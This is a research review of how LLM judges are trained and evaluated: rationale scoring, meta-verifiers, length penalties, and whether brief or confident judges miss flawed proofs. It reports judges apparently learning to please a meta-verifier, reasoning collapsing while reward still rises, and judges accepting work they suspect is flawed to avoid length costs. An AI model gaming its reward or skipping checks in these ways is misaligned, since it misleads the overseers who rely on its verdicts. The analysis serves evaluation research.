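Good human explanations are expensive, and there can be more than one valid reason for a verdict. Sun and colleagues therefore developed a method, DeCert, that needs to know only the right verdict. It scores a rationale on three tests:

- Soundness: are the claims true, and do the conclusions follow from them? A conclusion gets no more credit than the weakest claim it depends on.
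- Coverage: does the rationale address the issues that matter? Another model lists up to six issues beforehand, without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support: do the verified claims add up to the verdict?

In one DeCert example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gives about five minutes. Two rationales conclude that A is better. One identifies the conversion error, but the other calls B's five minutes factually correct and bases its verdict mostly on A's presentation. A verdict-only reward would score the two rationales equally. DeCert gives both full marks for decision support but very different scores for soundness (0.94 and 0.23) and coverage (1.0 and 0.5).

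The decision support test treats anything the rationale leaves out as possible evidence for the other answer. For coding and science questions, the weights are 40% for correctness, 25% for following instructions, 20% for completeness and 15% for clarity. If the rationale establishes only that A is more correct, the other 60% could all favour B. In the worst case A loses by 0.20, which is a score of 0.40 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, A wins by at least 0.30 and the score rises to 0.65.

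DeCert then takes the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale that fails one test completely scores zero overall. The researchers used these scores to build pairs of better and worse judgments, including about 3,000 pairs in which both verdicts were right. They trained two 8B models to prefer the better judgment in each pair. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 52.0% with DeCert and 48.3% when trained on the same data using only verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.6% and 39.1%, respectively. This version of the benchmark counts a verdict only if the judge picks the same answer when the order of the answers is reversed.

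DeCert is worst at detecting the error that most resembles premature closure, the omission of key issues. When Sun and colleagues deliberately damaged rationales, the combined score detected only 67.4% of those with key issues removed, compared with 89.5% of those with fabricated evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict. The coverage test also depends on a list of issues written by GPT-4o-mini, which in a trial on 500 cases found only about 29% of the issues that people had identified. A judge could therefore overlook a serious flaw without losing any credit for coverage.

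#### Catching invented defects

Shao and colleagues wanted to stop their proof judge from earning rewards for imaginary mistakes. They used experts' ratings of the judge's analyses to train a second model, a meta-verifier, which checks whether the defects the judge reports exist and whether they justify the score. The judge's reward was then the product of three parts, one each for correct format, an accurate score and the quality of the analysis.

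The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the judge may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Even if the analyses really did improve, the improvement did not make the judge's scores more accurate.

### Do worse reasons mean more missed flaws?

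A judge's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so this evidence doesn't show that verdict-only training makes judges miss more flaws. A judge could check both answers carefully and then write a poor summary, or guess and then write a convincing one. Sun and colleagues say their results don't establish that the rationales match the model's decision process.

In one test, DeCert's rationales did depend more on the answers being judged. The researchers edited one of two answers so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of that issue 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards. This makes it less likely that the judge is repeating a stock explanation, although the test measured changes in its reasons, not in its choice of winner.

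Research on problem-solving models suggests that a model could decide on an answer early and explain it later. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model only for correct answers on 40 puzzle tasks. They then cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell for 19 of the 40 tasks. For 18 tasks it ended up close to zero, which means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason.

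Reasoning that has little influence on a model's answer isn't necessarily a fault. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and gave a reader little help in finding the answer, a model that learned to answer directly did about as well. The reasoning's influence rose reliably only when training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, perhaps because the model needed reasoning to solve those tasks. A judge might likewise skip the checks on easy work without missing anything, and skipping them would do harm only on work that needs them.

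#### How reliable are the grades?

In most of these studies, language models graded the reasons. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's grades with human ones in only 53 cases, and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1). But for two of their three benchmarks, Gemini had written the reference reasons after being told which answer was supposed to win. Wang and colleagues suspect that their judge likewise settles on a verdict before writing its reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge in the study, at 1.6% to 5.6%, as might be expected when its own reasons were the standard.

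Wang and colleagues got nearly identical scores when they used a different model to match the reasons, so the scores don't depend much on the choice of model, though two models can make the same mistakes. An advantage of their study is that the points came from people.

#### Judging a single piece of work

A judge can also pick the better of two answers after noticing one difference, without having to find the winner's flaws, even disqualifying ones. In the light beam example, the judge that endorsed B's wrong answer still chose correctly. If it had seen B alone, it might well have accepted it.

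The most relevant evidence comes from judges of single proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on about 20,000 proofs, each labelled correct or incorrect. The reward depended on the verdict, but a second model cancelled it if the reasoning was garbled or repetitive, or ended in an abrupt, unsupported conclusion. The second model flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of the judge's outputs in one sample, so the training rewarded the verdict almost entirely.

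The 8B judge became better at rejecting flawed proofs:

| Type of error | Share of the 97 flawed proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Made-up conclusions | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Together, these figures mean that its true negative rate rose from about 44% to 57%. Its overall accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, which implies that its true positive rate stayed at about 90%, so the judge didn't simply become stricter. This result is the best evidence against the idea that rewarding verdicts must make a judge overlook more flaws.

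The judge may still have learned some shortcuts. Training improved its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on the original test proofs, but by only 1.5 to 3.3 points when Yang and colleagues rewrote those proofs in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article.

The effect on a judge's reasoning probably depends heavily on what the label means. Shao and colleagues report that models rewarded for correct final answers often call a proof valid even when it has obvious logical flaws. Those models could earn their reward without assessing an argument. In Yang and colleagues' data, a proof's label depends on whether the argument works, so finding the flaw is a good way to earn the reward. When the label instead records which of two answers people liked, formatting and tone are more likely to predict it.

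#### A bias towards quick acceptance

Yang and colleagues also found that this kind of training can fail badly. Early in training, their judges tended to accept proofs, and the acceptances were much shorter than the rejections, which had to explain where the error was. A common version of the training algorithm gives every attempt the same total influence, regardless of length, and divides that influence equally among its words. If an acceptance takes 200 words and a rejection takes 2,000, each word of the acceptance has ten times the influence. Training therefore reinforced quick acceptances especially strongly when they happened to be right.

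With this version of the algorithm, the judge's reasoning shrank until it was almost empty, even though the reward still looked good. A version that gives every word equal influence made the judge write longer and longer text, much of it repetitive. The researchers avoided both problems by mixing the two versions.

A developer who watched only the reward could easily have missed the first failure. That failure also shows that a technical choice unrelated to saving computing time can drastically shorten a judge's reasoning during training, even without a length penalty.

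## What does a length penalty remove from a model's reasoning?

A length penalty can remove useful checks as well as padding. Strong or poorly designed penalties have made models less accurate, and one eliminated a model's reasoning. More careful training has shortened reasoning by half or more with little or no loss of accuracy. But almost all of this evidence comes from models that solve problems. A length penalty may harm a judge more, because checking is most of a judge's job.

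### When skipping a check pays

The simplest reward with a length penalty is:

R = 1 − c × tokens if the verdict is correct, and R = −c × tokens if it isn't

A token is a word or part of a word, and c is a small constant that the developer chooses.

Suppose a judge rejects 40% of flawed work after a brief look, but 90% if it uses another 600 tokens to check carefully. Its verdicts on sound work are the same either way. If 10% of the items are flawed, the check raises accuracy by 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.05. With a penalty of c = 0.0001 per token, the extra 600 tokens reduce its reward by 0.06. The judge therefore gets a higher reward by skipping the check, although it then misses 60% of the flawed work instead of 10%.

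If half the items are flawed, the same check raises accuracy by 0.25, which is more than the 0.06 length penalty. At this penalty, checking improves the net score when more than 12% of the items are flawed. A developer could therefore avoid the problem by halving the penalty or adding more flawed examples.

A judge trained with a length penalty could learn to check only work that looks suspicious. This would save tokens and still catch many flaws, but the judge would miss flaws in work that looks sound.

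### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

The training algorithm described earlier weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. Suppose a judge makes four attempts and reaches the right verdict every time:

| Tokens | Reward if c = 0.0001 | Weight | Reward if c = 0.000001 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.98 | +1.34 | 0.9998 | +1.34 |
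| 400 | 0.96 | +0.45 | 0.9996 | +0.45 |
| 600 | 0.94 | −0.45 | 0.9994 | −0.45 |
| 800 | 0.92 | −1.34 | 0.9992 | −1.34 |

The weights are the same for both penalties because dividing by the standard deviation cancels c. Without a penalty, all four rewards would be 1 and the group would have no effect on training, so adding a penalty, however small, makes the group train the judge only to be brief. Training discourages the 800-token attempt even if it was the only one that examined every line. Its weight of −1.34 is slightly lower than the −1.29 for a wrong verdict in the earlier example with eight attempts.

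Groups like this can be common. When Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge to choose between two answers, all its attempts agreed in 78% of groups. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, because that would have magnified small differences in another part of the reward. In a separate training run they did divide by it, but never by less than 0.05. Under that rule, the shortest and longest attempts in the table would get weights of ±0.60 with the larger penalty and ±0.006 with the smaller one.

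### Models that stopped reasoning

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, applied the simple reward to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Before this training, the model solved 53.9% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and wrote 78.4 tokens on average. After 50 training steps, it solved 35.6% and wrote 29.4 tokens on average. Its accuracy also fell on three other sets of problems, including an easy one where it dropped from 97.8% to 83.9%.

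The penalty was heavy. At 0.005 per token, it initially subtracted about 0.39 from the reward for an average trace. The model's average reward on GSM8K, calculated from these figures, still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so the damage did not show up in the reward.

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar collapse. With a plain length penalty, a model's outputs became 89.9% shorter and its accuracy fell by 13.42%. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps, so a short trial might have missed the decline.

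Reasoning shortened by a length penalty can grow longer again as training continues. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training Qwen3-4B on mathematics. At first the model wrote less without losing accuracy. Then its average length began to rise, mainly because its wrong answers grew longer. He, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution.

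The most extreme case comes from Raj and colleagues, who trained a model to write answers that an AI judge would score highly. The judge couldn't see the model's reasoning. The reasoning changed in length during training, so the researchers tried to control it by giving a bonus for the shortest trace. The average trace shrank from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge gave the answers better scores. They then tried rewarding a target length, which shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit.

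In that experiment, the length bonus applied to the model that wrote the answers, not to the judge's reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how easily reasoning can disappear, but it doesn't measure how many flaws a judge would miss without reasoning.

### A loss that an ordinary test missed

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to judging. The models chose between fixed options, such as whether or not an AI agent had completed its task, and gave each option a probability. The reward was how much the reasoning improved these probabilities, minus 0.0001 for every token above a set budget.

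In the DecisionPivot test, most questions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. In one question, a policy requires human review of data exports under a legal hold, unless the export has fewer than 100 records. The request is for 8 records and qualifies for approval under another rule. Before reasoning, the largest model assigned a 57% probability to human review. It then wrote 159 tokens of reasoning, identified the exception, and assigned a 99.5% probability to approval.

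The table shows results for a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. For DecisionPivot, a pair counts only if the model gets both questions right.

| Training | Average trace on ordinary questions | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on DecisionPivot pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 tokens | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
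| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

The tightest budget lowered the model's score on the pairs by 7.5 points but did not lower its score on ordinary questions. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the shorter reasoning was just as good. A similar test for a judge could pair each sound proof with a copy that has one invalid step.

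Accuracy fell most on questions where the model had needed to reason longest. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions where the original trace was shorter than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where it was between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens.

With the 2,048-token budget, the penalty cut a 9-billion-parameter model's average trace on ordinary questions from 2,494 tokens to 601 and raised its accuracy on the pairs from 53.3% to 61.1%. Before this training, more than half of its traces had reached the 4,096-token limit, often because the model was repeating itself. Removing those loops helped its accuracy more than the lost reasoning hurt it. The largest model already wrote short traces, and the penalty hardly affected it.

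### Cutting length without losing accuracy

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that earlier losses in accuracy came from the training method, not the length penalty. They used one of the crudest penalties, which gives no reward to any answer over a length limit. With several changes to the training, they shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs by more than 70% without reducing its accuracy.

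One change was to discard problems on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward. Early in training, nearly half the problems had no rewarded attempts, mostly because every attempt was too long. Later, the model solved about 40% of the problems on every attempt, and training on these easy problems pushed it towards answers much shorter than the limit required. Discarding problems with identical rewards would also fix the issue in the second example above.

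Training algorithms usually limit how much one update can change the probability of a token. Liu and colleagues found that the tokens this limit affected most often included words that models use when they reconsider, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Raising the limit helped the model keep exploring different lines of reasoning. Some of the damage blamed on length penalties may therefore come from this limit, which has nothing to do with length.

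Other researchers make the penalty depend on how hard a problem is. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Dense, Not Long* that a plain penalty can treat a correct answer as too long even when it is no longer than the other correct ones. Suppose half the attempts are correct, with an average length of 600 tokens, and wrong attempts get zero reward. Those zeros lower the group average, so the algorithm in effect compares each correct answer with a length of 300 tokens. Peng and colleagues compare correct answers only with each other, and weaken the penalty when few attempts are correct.

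They tested both penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Adaptive penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The adaptive penalty saved tokens without lowering accuracy on either test. Peng and colleagues expected the plain penalty to suppress necessary reasoning on hard problems, but it did the most harm on GSM8K, their easiest test, where it removed three quarters of the text. This may be the effect shown in the second worked example, because a model is more likely to get every attempt right on easy problems.

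The comparison with unpenalized training matters because reinforcement learning can improve a model enough to hide the harm from a penalty. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a small model's average accuracy across six tests rose from 42.3% before training to 42.7% after training with a static penalty on each step. The same training without a penalty raised it to 45.7%, so the static penalty lowered the final accuracy by three points. With an adaptive penalty, the model reached 46.5% and used about a third fewer tokens than it did after training without one.

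### What the shorter traces leave out

*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) looked at which kinds of reasoning a length penalty removes. The researchers multiplied the penalty by the share of attempts that solved the problem, so the penalty for extra tokens was largest on easy problems. The trained model used about five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell only from 81% to 80%.

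The researchers then counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after training:

| Kind of reasoning | Typical sign | Before, per answer | After, per answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "check", "verify" | 7.1 | 2.4 | −66% |
| Backtracking | "wait", "actually" | 34.9 | 13.3 | −62% |
| Planning | "first", "next" | 24.0 | 10.8 | −55% |
| Problem setup | "given that" | 17.1 | 7.9 | −54% |
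| Conclusions | "therefore", "thus" | 36.6 | 17.0 | −54% |
| Repetition | Repeated phrases or calculations | 269.3 | 125.9 | −53% |
| Exploration | "what if", "suppose" | 82.9 | 43.2 | −48% |

The answers became about half as long overall, and verification and backtracking shrank more than the rest. A judge seems to need these kinds of reasoning most. The counts are crude, though, because a model can check a calculation without writing "check" and can write "wait" without backtracking.

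A model can also backtrack less because it makes fewer false starts. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model first to judge solutions, half of them correct, and then to solve problems. It was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on mathematics than a model trained for the same number of steps only to solve problems, and its answers were 42% shorter. It also used fewer words such as "but" that signal a change of direction. Duo and colleagues think it had learned to reject bad approaches before writing them out.

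That experiment had no length penalty, so the model could write more where this helped. On logic puzzles, its answers were 22% longer than the other model's, and its accuracy was 3.2 points higher. Training it only as a judge didn't shorten its solutions. On one set of AIME problems, it still averaged about 22,400 tokens after that stage, compared with 12,900 after both stages.

#### Does reflection usually change the answer?

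When a model solves a problem, much of its later reflection only confirms an answer it already has. Chen and colleagues, cited by Xiang and colleagues, found that models keep writing after they reach a correct solution and try fewer new strategies as they go on.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a penalty aimed at this extra text. If the final answer is correct, the penalty is:

penalty = tokens after the first correct answer ÷ total tokens

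The penalty is zero if the final answer is wrong. A 1,000-token solution that first states the right answer at token 600 loses 0.4 of its reward, while one that states a wrong answer at token 600 and corrects it at token 950 loses only 0.05. The model can therefore correct itself with little penalty, but it loses reward for rechecking an answer that was already right.

This penalty, together with some preparatory fine-tuning, cut Qwen3-8B's average output from about 8,300 tokens to 5,900 and its accuracy from 69.9% to 68.7%. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote 40% less, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. Most of the removed text was evidently unnecessary, but some of it was useful.

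It makes sense that the loss is small, because text after a correct answer can't make that answer more correct. But the model has no confirmation that its first answer is right when it either checks the answer or stops, so a penalty on checks that turn out to be unnecessary can also discourage checks that would have caught a mistake.

This kind of penalty could do much more harm to a judge. Suppose a judge writes that a proof looks valid after 50 tokens and then spends 600 tokens checking it. If the proof is sound, the penalty is 600 ÷ 650, or about 0.92, which is nearly the whole reward. The judge could avoid the penalty by finishing its check before giving a verdict, which might be a good habit, or by stopping after 50 tokens and skipping the check.

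### Why judging may be different

A model that solves problems still has to work out an answer even if it no longer double-checks, so the shortened solutions contain most of the calculation. But a judge that no longer checks a proof may be left with only its first impression.

Rewarding correct answers also does less to discourage a judge from skipping the work than it does a model solving math problems. A model that guesses on AIME problems will almost never earn the reward, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a judge that accepts everything will usually be right if flawed work is rare.

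Adaptive penalties may also protect a judge less well. They penalise long reasoning less on items that the model usually gets wrong, but the model can benefit from this only if it recognises such items. A hard mathematics problem often looks hard, whereas a proof with one subtle invalid step can look sound until the judge has checked it. A judge that tends to accept proofs will usually be right about the sound ones, so the penalty will be strongest on them and weakest on the flawed ones. Since the judge can't tell them apart at the start, it may learn to read both quickly.

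Reasoning also changed many more answers in the decision experiment than research on reflection might suggest. The largest model in the study by Zhuang and colleagues reasoned only when it was less than 90% confident in its first answer, which was the case for 61% of the DecisionPivot questions. On those questions, reasoning corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94, raising accuracy from 57% to 93%. The comparison with reflection isn't quite fair, because the model gave these first answers before writing any reasoning. DecisionPivot also consists largely of questions that need careful computation.

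The best evidence that a judge can do without long reasoning comes from the story-flaw experiment in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty was 0.5 times the answer's share of the maximum length. Without the penalty, answers were about 115 tokens long and accuracy was 88.7%. With it, answers were about 17 tokens long and accuracy was 91.9%. Seventeen tokens leave almost no room for a written check, so the model must have done most of its checking while reading the story, or relied on cues that happened to predict the label. The researchers suggest that a length penalty may suit yes-or-no tasks better than long-form writing. Most judging is closer to a yes-or-no task, although a plot hole may be easier to spot without written reasoning than an invalid step in a long proof. Accuracy also counts missed flaws and false alarms together,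 so the model could have improved overall while missing more flaws.

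## Do judges that reason less miss more flaws?

Judges that reason less are often less accurate, but most studies don't report how many of the extra mistakes are missed flaws. Reasoning seems to help most when a judge has no correct answer to compare the work with. Small judges that have one often do just as well with a one-word verdict. Some judges with plenty of room to reason still passed almost every solution that had a wrong number in the middle. Most of this evidence comes from judges that researchers cut short or told to be brief. Training a judge to be brief could have a different effect, and very few experiments test that.

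### One-word verdicts

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had two language models answer 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. They then asked 16 small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) whether each answer was correct, which produced 64,824 judgments per judge in each of two settings. In the quick setting, the judge had 10 tokens and had to reply with one word. In the other, it had up to 8,192 tokens and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Three of the judges always reason at length, so only 13 could do both.

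Of the 13 judges, 8 were more accurate with quick verdicts on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with long reasoning on general reasoning. The table gives accuracy for five of the judges, with the quick-verdict figure before the reasoning figure. GSM-Plus contains altered grade-school mathematics problems, and WinoGrande contains questions about what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

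| Judge | GSM-Plus | WinoGrande | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% → 91.6% | 71.4% → 94.6% | 87.6% → 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2% → 94.5% | 64.4% → 85.4% | 77.5% → 86.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0% → 90.3% | 93.9% → 92.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4% → 89.7% | 91.6% → 75.5% | 86.8% → 83.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% → 67.5% | 48.6% → 70.5% | 43.2% → 65.5% |

Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy rose 23 points on one set of questions and fell 6 on another. The five judges that did better on mathematics with reasoning all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so reasoning may partly make up for a weak model.

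Laddha and colleagues suggest that quick verdicts work on mathematics because the judge only has to match a number with the correct one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also had the correct answers to the general questions and could have compared letters without working out what the ambiguous word meant.

#### What the test leaves out

The experiment provides little evidence about whether brief judges miss bad arguments. Both prompts instructed the judge to look only at the final answer and ignore the reasoning steps, and a program scored its verdicts by checking that answer. This scoring could even count against a judge for finding a flaw. The earlier proof about n² − 1 reaches the correct answer, 8, so a judge that read line 3 and rejected the proof would have been marked wrong, while one that accepted it because of the answer would have been marked right.

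In the study by Laddha and colleagues, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges in the quick setting were acceptances of a wrong answer. The two models that answered the questions were right about 68% of the time. If Phi-4's errors split the same way, it accepted about 94% of the right answers and rejected roughly 80% of the wrong ones. Laddha and colleagues don't report this split for the long setting, so we can't tell whether reasoning would have caught more wrong answers.

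Even 80% may be too low. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, nearly all of the stronger judges scored about 88%, whether or not they reasoned. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the best ones scored just under 80% in both settings. Laddha and colleagues blame the need for common sense, but these judges were given the correct letter. When different models all get the same score on such an easy comparison, it seems more likely that the program misread some answers and counted correct verdicts as errors.

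### Thinking without a reference answer

Reasoning helped much more in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The study tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, normally without a reference. Users can turn Qwen3's thinking mode on or off, so the study could compare each model with itself. The researchers showed each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first or second answer wouldn't affect the results. The table shows accuracy without thinking, then with it.

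| Task | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

The average gain from thinking was about 10 points at every judge size, but it varied a lot between tasks. Even with thinking, the smallest judge scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, worse than guessing. It probably lacked the ability to judge those answers, and more reasoning can't make up for that.

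Qwen3-4B gained 19 points on reasoning tasks in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment but lost accuracy on mathematics in Laddha and colleagues' experiment. Having a reference answer is a likely reason for the difference. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-thinking 4B judge a good answer written by another model, its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, which closed almost half the gap with the thinking judge.

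Thinking also made the 4B judge less susceptible to padding. The researchers made the worse answer in some pairs longer and checked whether the judge gave the same verdict. It did 83.5% of the time with thinking and 73.9% without. This fits the idea that a judge relies more on how an answer looks when it doesn't reason.

Safety was an exception to the general pattern. A detailed list of criteria raised the 4B judge's accuracy on safety tasks to 95.3% without thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking but no list. On these tasks, defining what counted as a failure seems to have helped the judge more than giving it time to look for one.

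Reasoning also helps judges with tasks other than choosing between two answers. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge estimated how far AI agents had got with household, science and shopping tasks, and its estimates were more accurate with reasoning. But stronger models may gain less. In the earlier comparison of thinking and non-thinking judges, GPT-5 gave much better reasons with thinking, but its verdicts were slightly less accurate.

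### Do judges write more about bad work?

A judge of translations typically has to list the errors it finds and rate their severity. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita et al., 2025) measured how closely such judges agree with people. One judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons.

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its correlation with human scores from 0.47 to 0.58 on English-to-German translations and from 0.49 to 0.57 on Chinese-to-English ones. It made almost no difference on translations from Hebrew (0.41 and 0.42) or on news summaries (0.34 in both cases).

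o3-mini also wrote more about translations that it scored lower. At the high setting, the correlation between the length of its reasoning and its score was −0.47 for translations and −0.21 for summaries. This concerns the judge's own opinion of the text, which may differ from a person's. It also doesn't show that longer reasoning uncovered more errors, because a judge that finds five errors has more to write down than a judge that finds none. DeepSeek-R1 showed practically no link between length and score.

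If rejecting work takes more words than accepting it, a length penalty reduces the reward for rejecting by more. Suppose a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, acceptances take 200 tokens, rejections take 800, and the penalty is 0.0005 per token. The total penalty is then 0.10 for accepting and 0.40 for rejecting. If a judge thinks a proof has probability p of being flawed, its expected reward is (1 − p) − 0.10 for accepting and p − 0.40 for rejecting. Rejecting has the higher expected reward only if p is above 0.65, so the judge does better by accepting a proof that it thinks has a 60% chance of being flawed. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the threshold is 0.53, close to the 0.5 it would be with no penalty.

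This would be a missed flaw without premature closure, since the judge has noticed the problem and accepts the work anyway. A judge could avoid this by learning to write shorter rejections. Still, the lengths in the example are plausible, because Yang and colleagues also saw their proof judges write much shorter acceptances than rejections.

Larionov and colleagues also compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, and the results were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people less than DeepSeek-V3 did on summaries overall (0.35 compared with 0.40) and on two of the three sets of translations. But it agreed with them much more on whether a summary is consistent with the article (0.57 compared with 0.33), which is the part of the task closest to looking for a disqualifying flaw. Reasoning didn't help every model on consistency, though. o3-mini scored about 0.24, while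 GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length, scored 0.43.

### Judges that reason only when unsure

Some judges try to save tokens by reasoning only about hard cases. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* first makes a snap choice between two answers, A and B. The 8-billion-parameter version takes about a tenth of a second to do this, compared with 27 seconds for full reasoning. It then uses two measures of confidence to decide whether to reason:

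- The gap between the probabilities it gives to A and B. If these are 0.97 and 0.02, the gap is 0.95.
- How little probability it gives to any reply other than A or B.

The judge skips lengthy reasoning if either confidence measure reaches its threshold. Each threshold is that measure's average on training examples where the snap choice was right.

On three benchmarks, a judge that could skip reasoning averaged 84.3% accuracy, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned. It skipped reasoning for 5,687 of 14,632 verdicts. Only 214 of those (3.8%) were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them.

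Reasoning can also make a judge's snap choice worse. On JudgeBench, full reasoning corrected 180 of 700 snap choices but changed 127 others from right to wrong. A judge that reasoned only when its snap choice was likely to be wrong could therefore be more accurate than one that always reasons.

#### Why confidence can let a flaw through

This approach has a weakness because it measures how sure the judge is, not whether it has checked anything. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* acknowledges that a judge can skip the reasoning when it is confidently wrong. A judge is likely to form a confident first impression of a proof with clean algebra, a familiar structure and one invalid step. It would then accept the proof without the check that might have changed its verdict. The physicians in the endocrinology study had a similar problem, since they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

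A judge can also have a low error rate on the cases where it skips reasoning and still miss a large share of the flaws. Suppose a similar judge sees 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are flawed. It confidently accepts 400 without reasoning and is right about 96% of them. The other 16 are flawed, which is almost a third of all the flawed proofs. The experiment can't show whether this happens in practice, because its judge chose between two answers rather than accepting or rejecting a single piece of work.

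One safeguard would be to make the judge reason about a random sample of the cases it was confident about. The developer could then estimate how many flaws the judge misses when it skips this reasoning, using a fraction of the compute needed to reason about every case.

### When long reasoning doesn't help

Allowing a judge to reason at length doesn't ensure that it checks the work. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested judges for a metric that counts a mathematical solution only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning. The test used 720 solutions with correct answers and four altered copies of each. Three judges assessed every version three times, usually with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows how many solutions each judge accepted.

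| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | About 85% | About 92% | About 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges rejected between 2% and 8% of the solutions in which only a number in the middle was changed. They rejected about as many of the unaltered ones, so they showed no sign of noticing the change. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually noticed a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

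Some of these misses may be less serious than they look. The researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps used the changed number, so a judge could reasonably have treated some of the changes as slips. The judges also may not have used all of the 16,384 tokens they were allowed. The results show that a generous limit isn't enough to prevent these misses, and that removing a length penalty might not be enough either.

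#### Running out of tokens

A judge can also reason for so long that it never reaches a verdict. Taşaltı and colleagues found that when Gemma 4, a model from Google, judged competition solutions written by Qwen3.5 models, it hit its length limit in 33% to 54% of cases, usually before writing a verdict. The rate was 2% to 14% for solutions written by smaller Gemma models.

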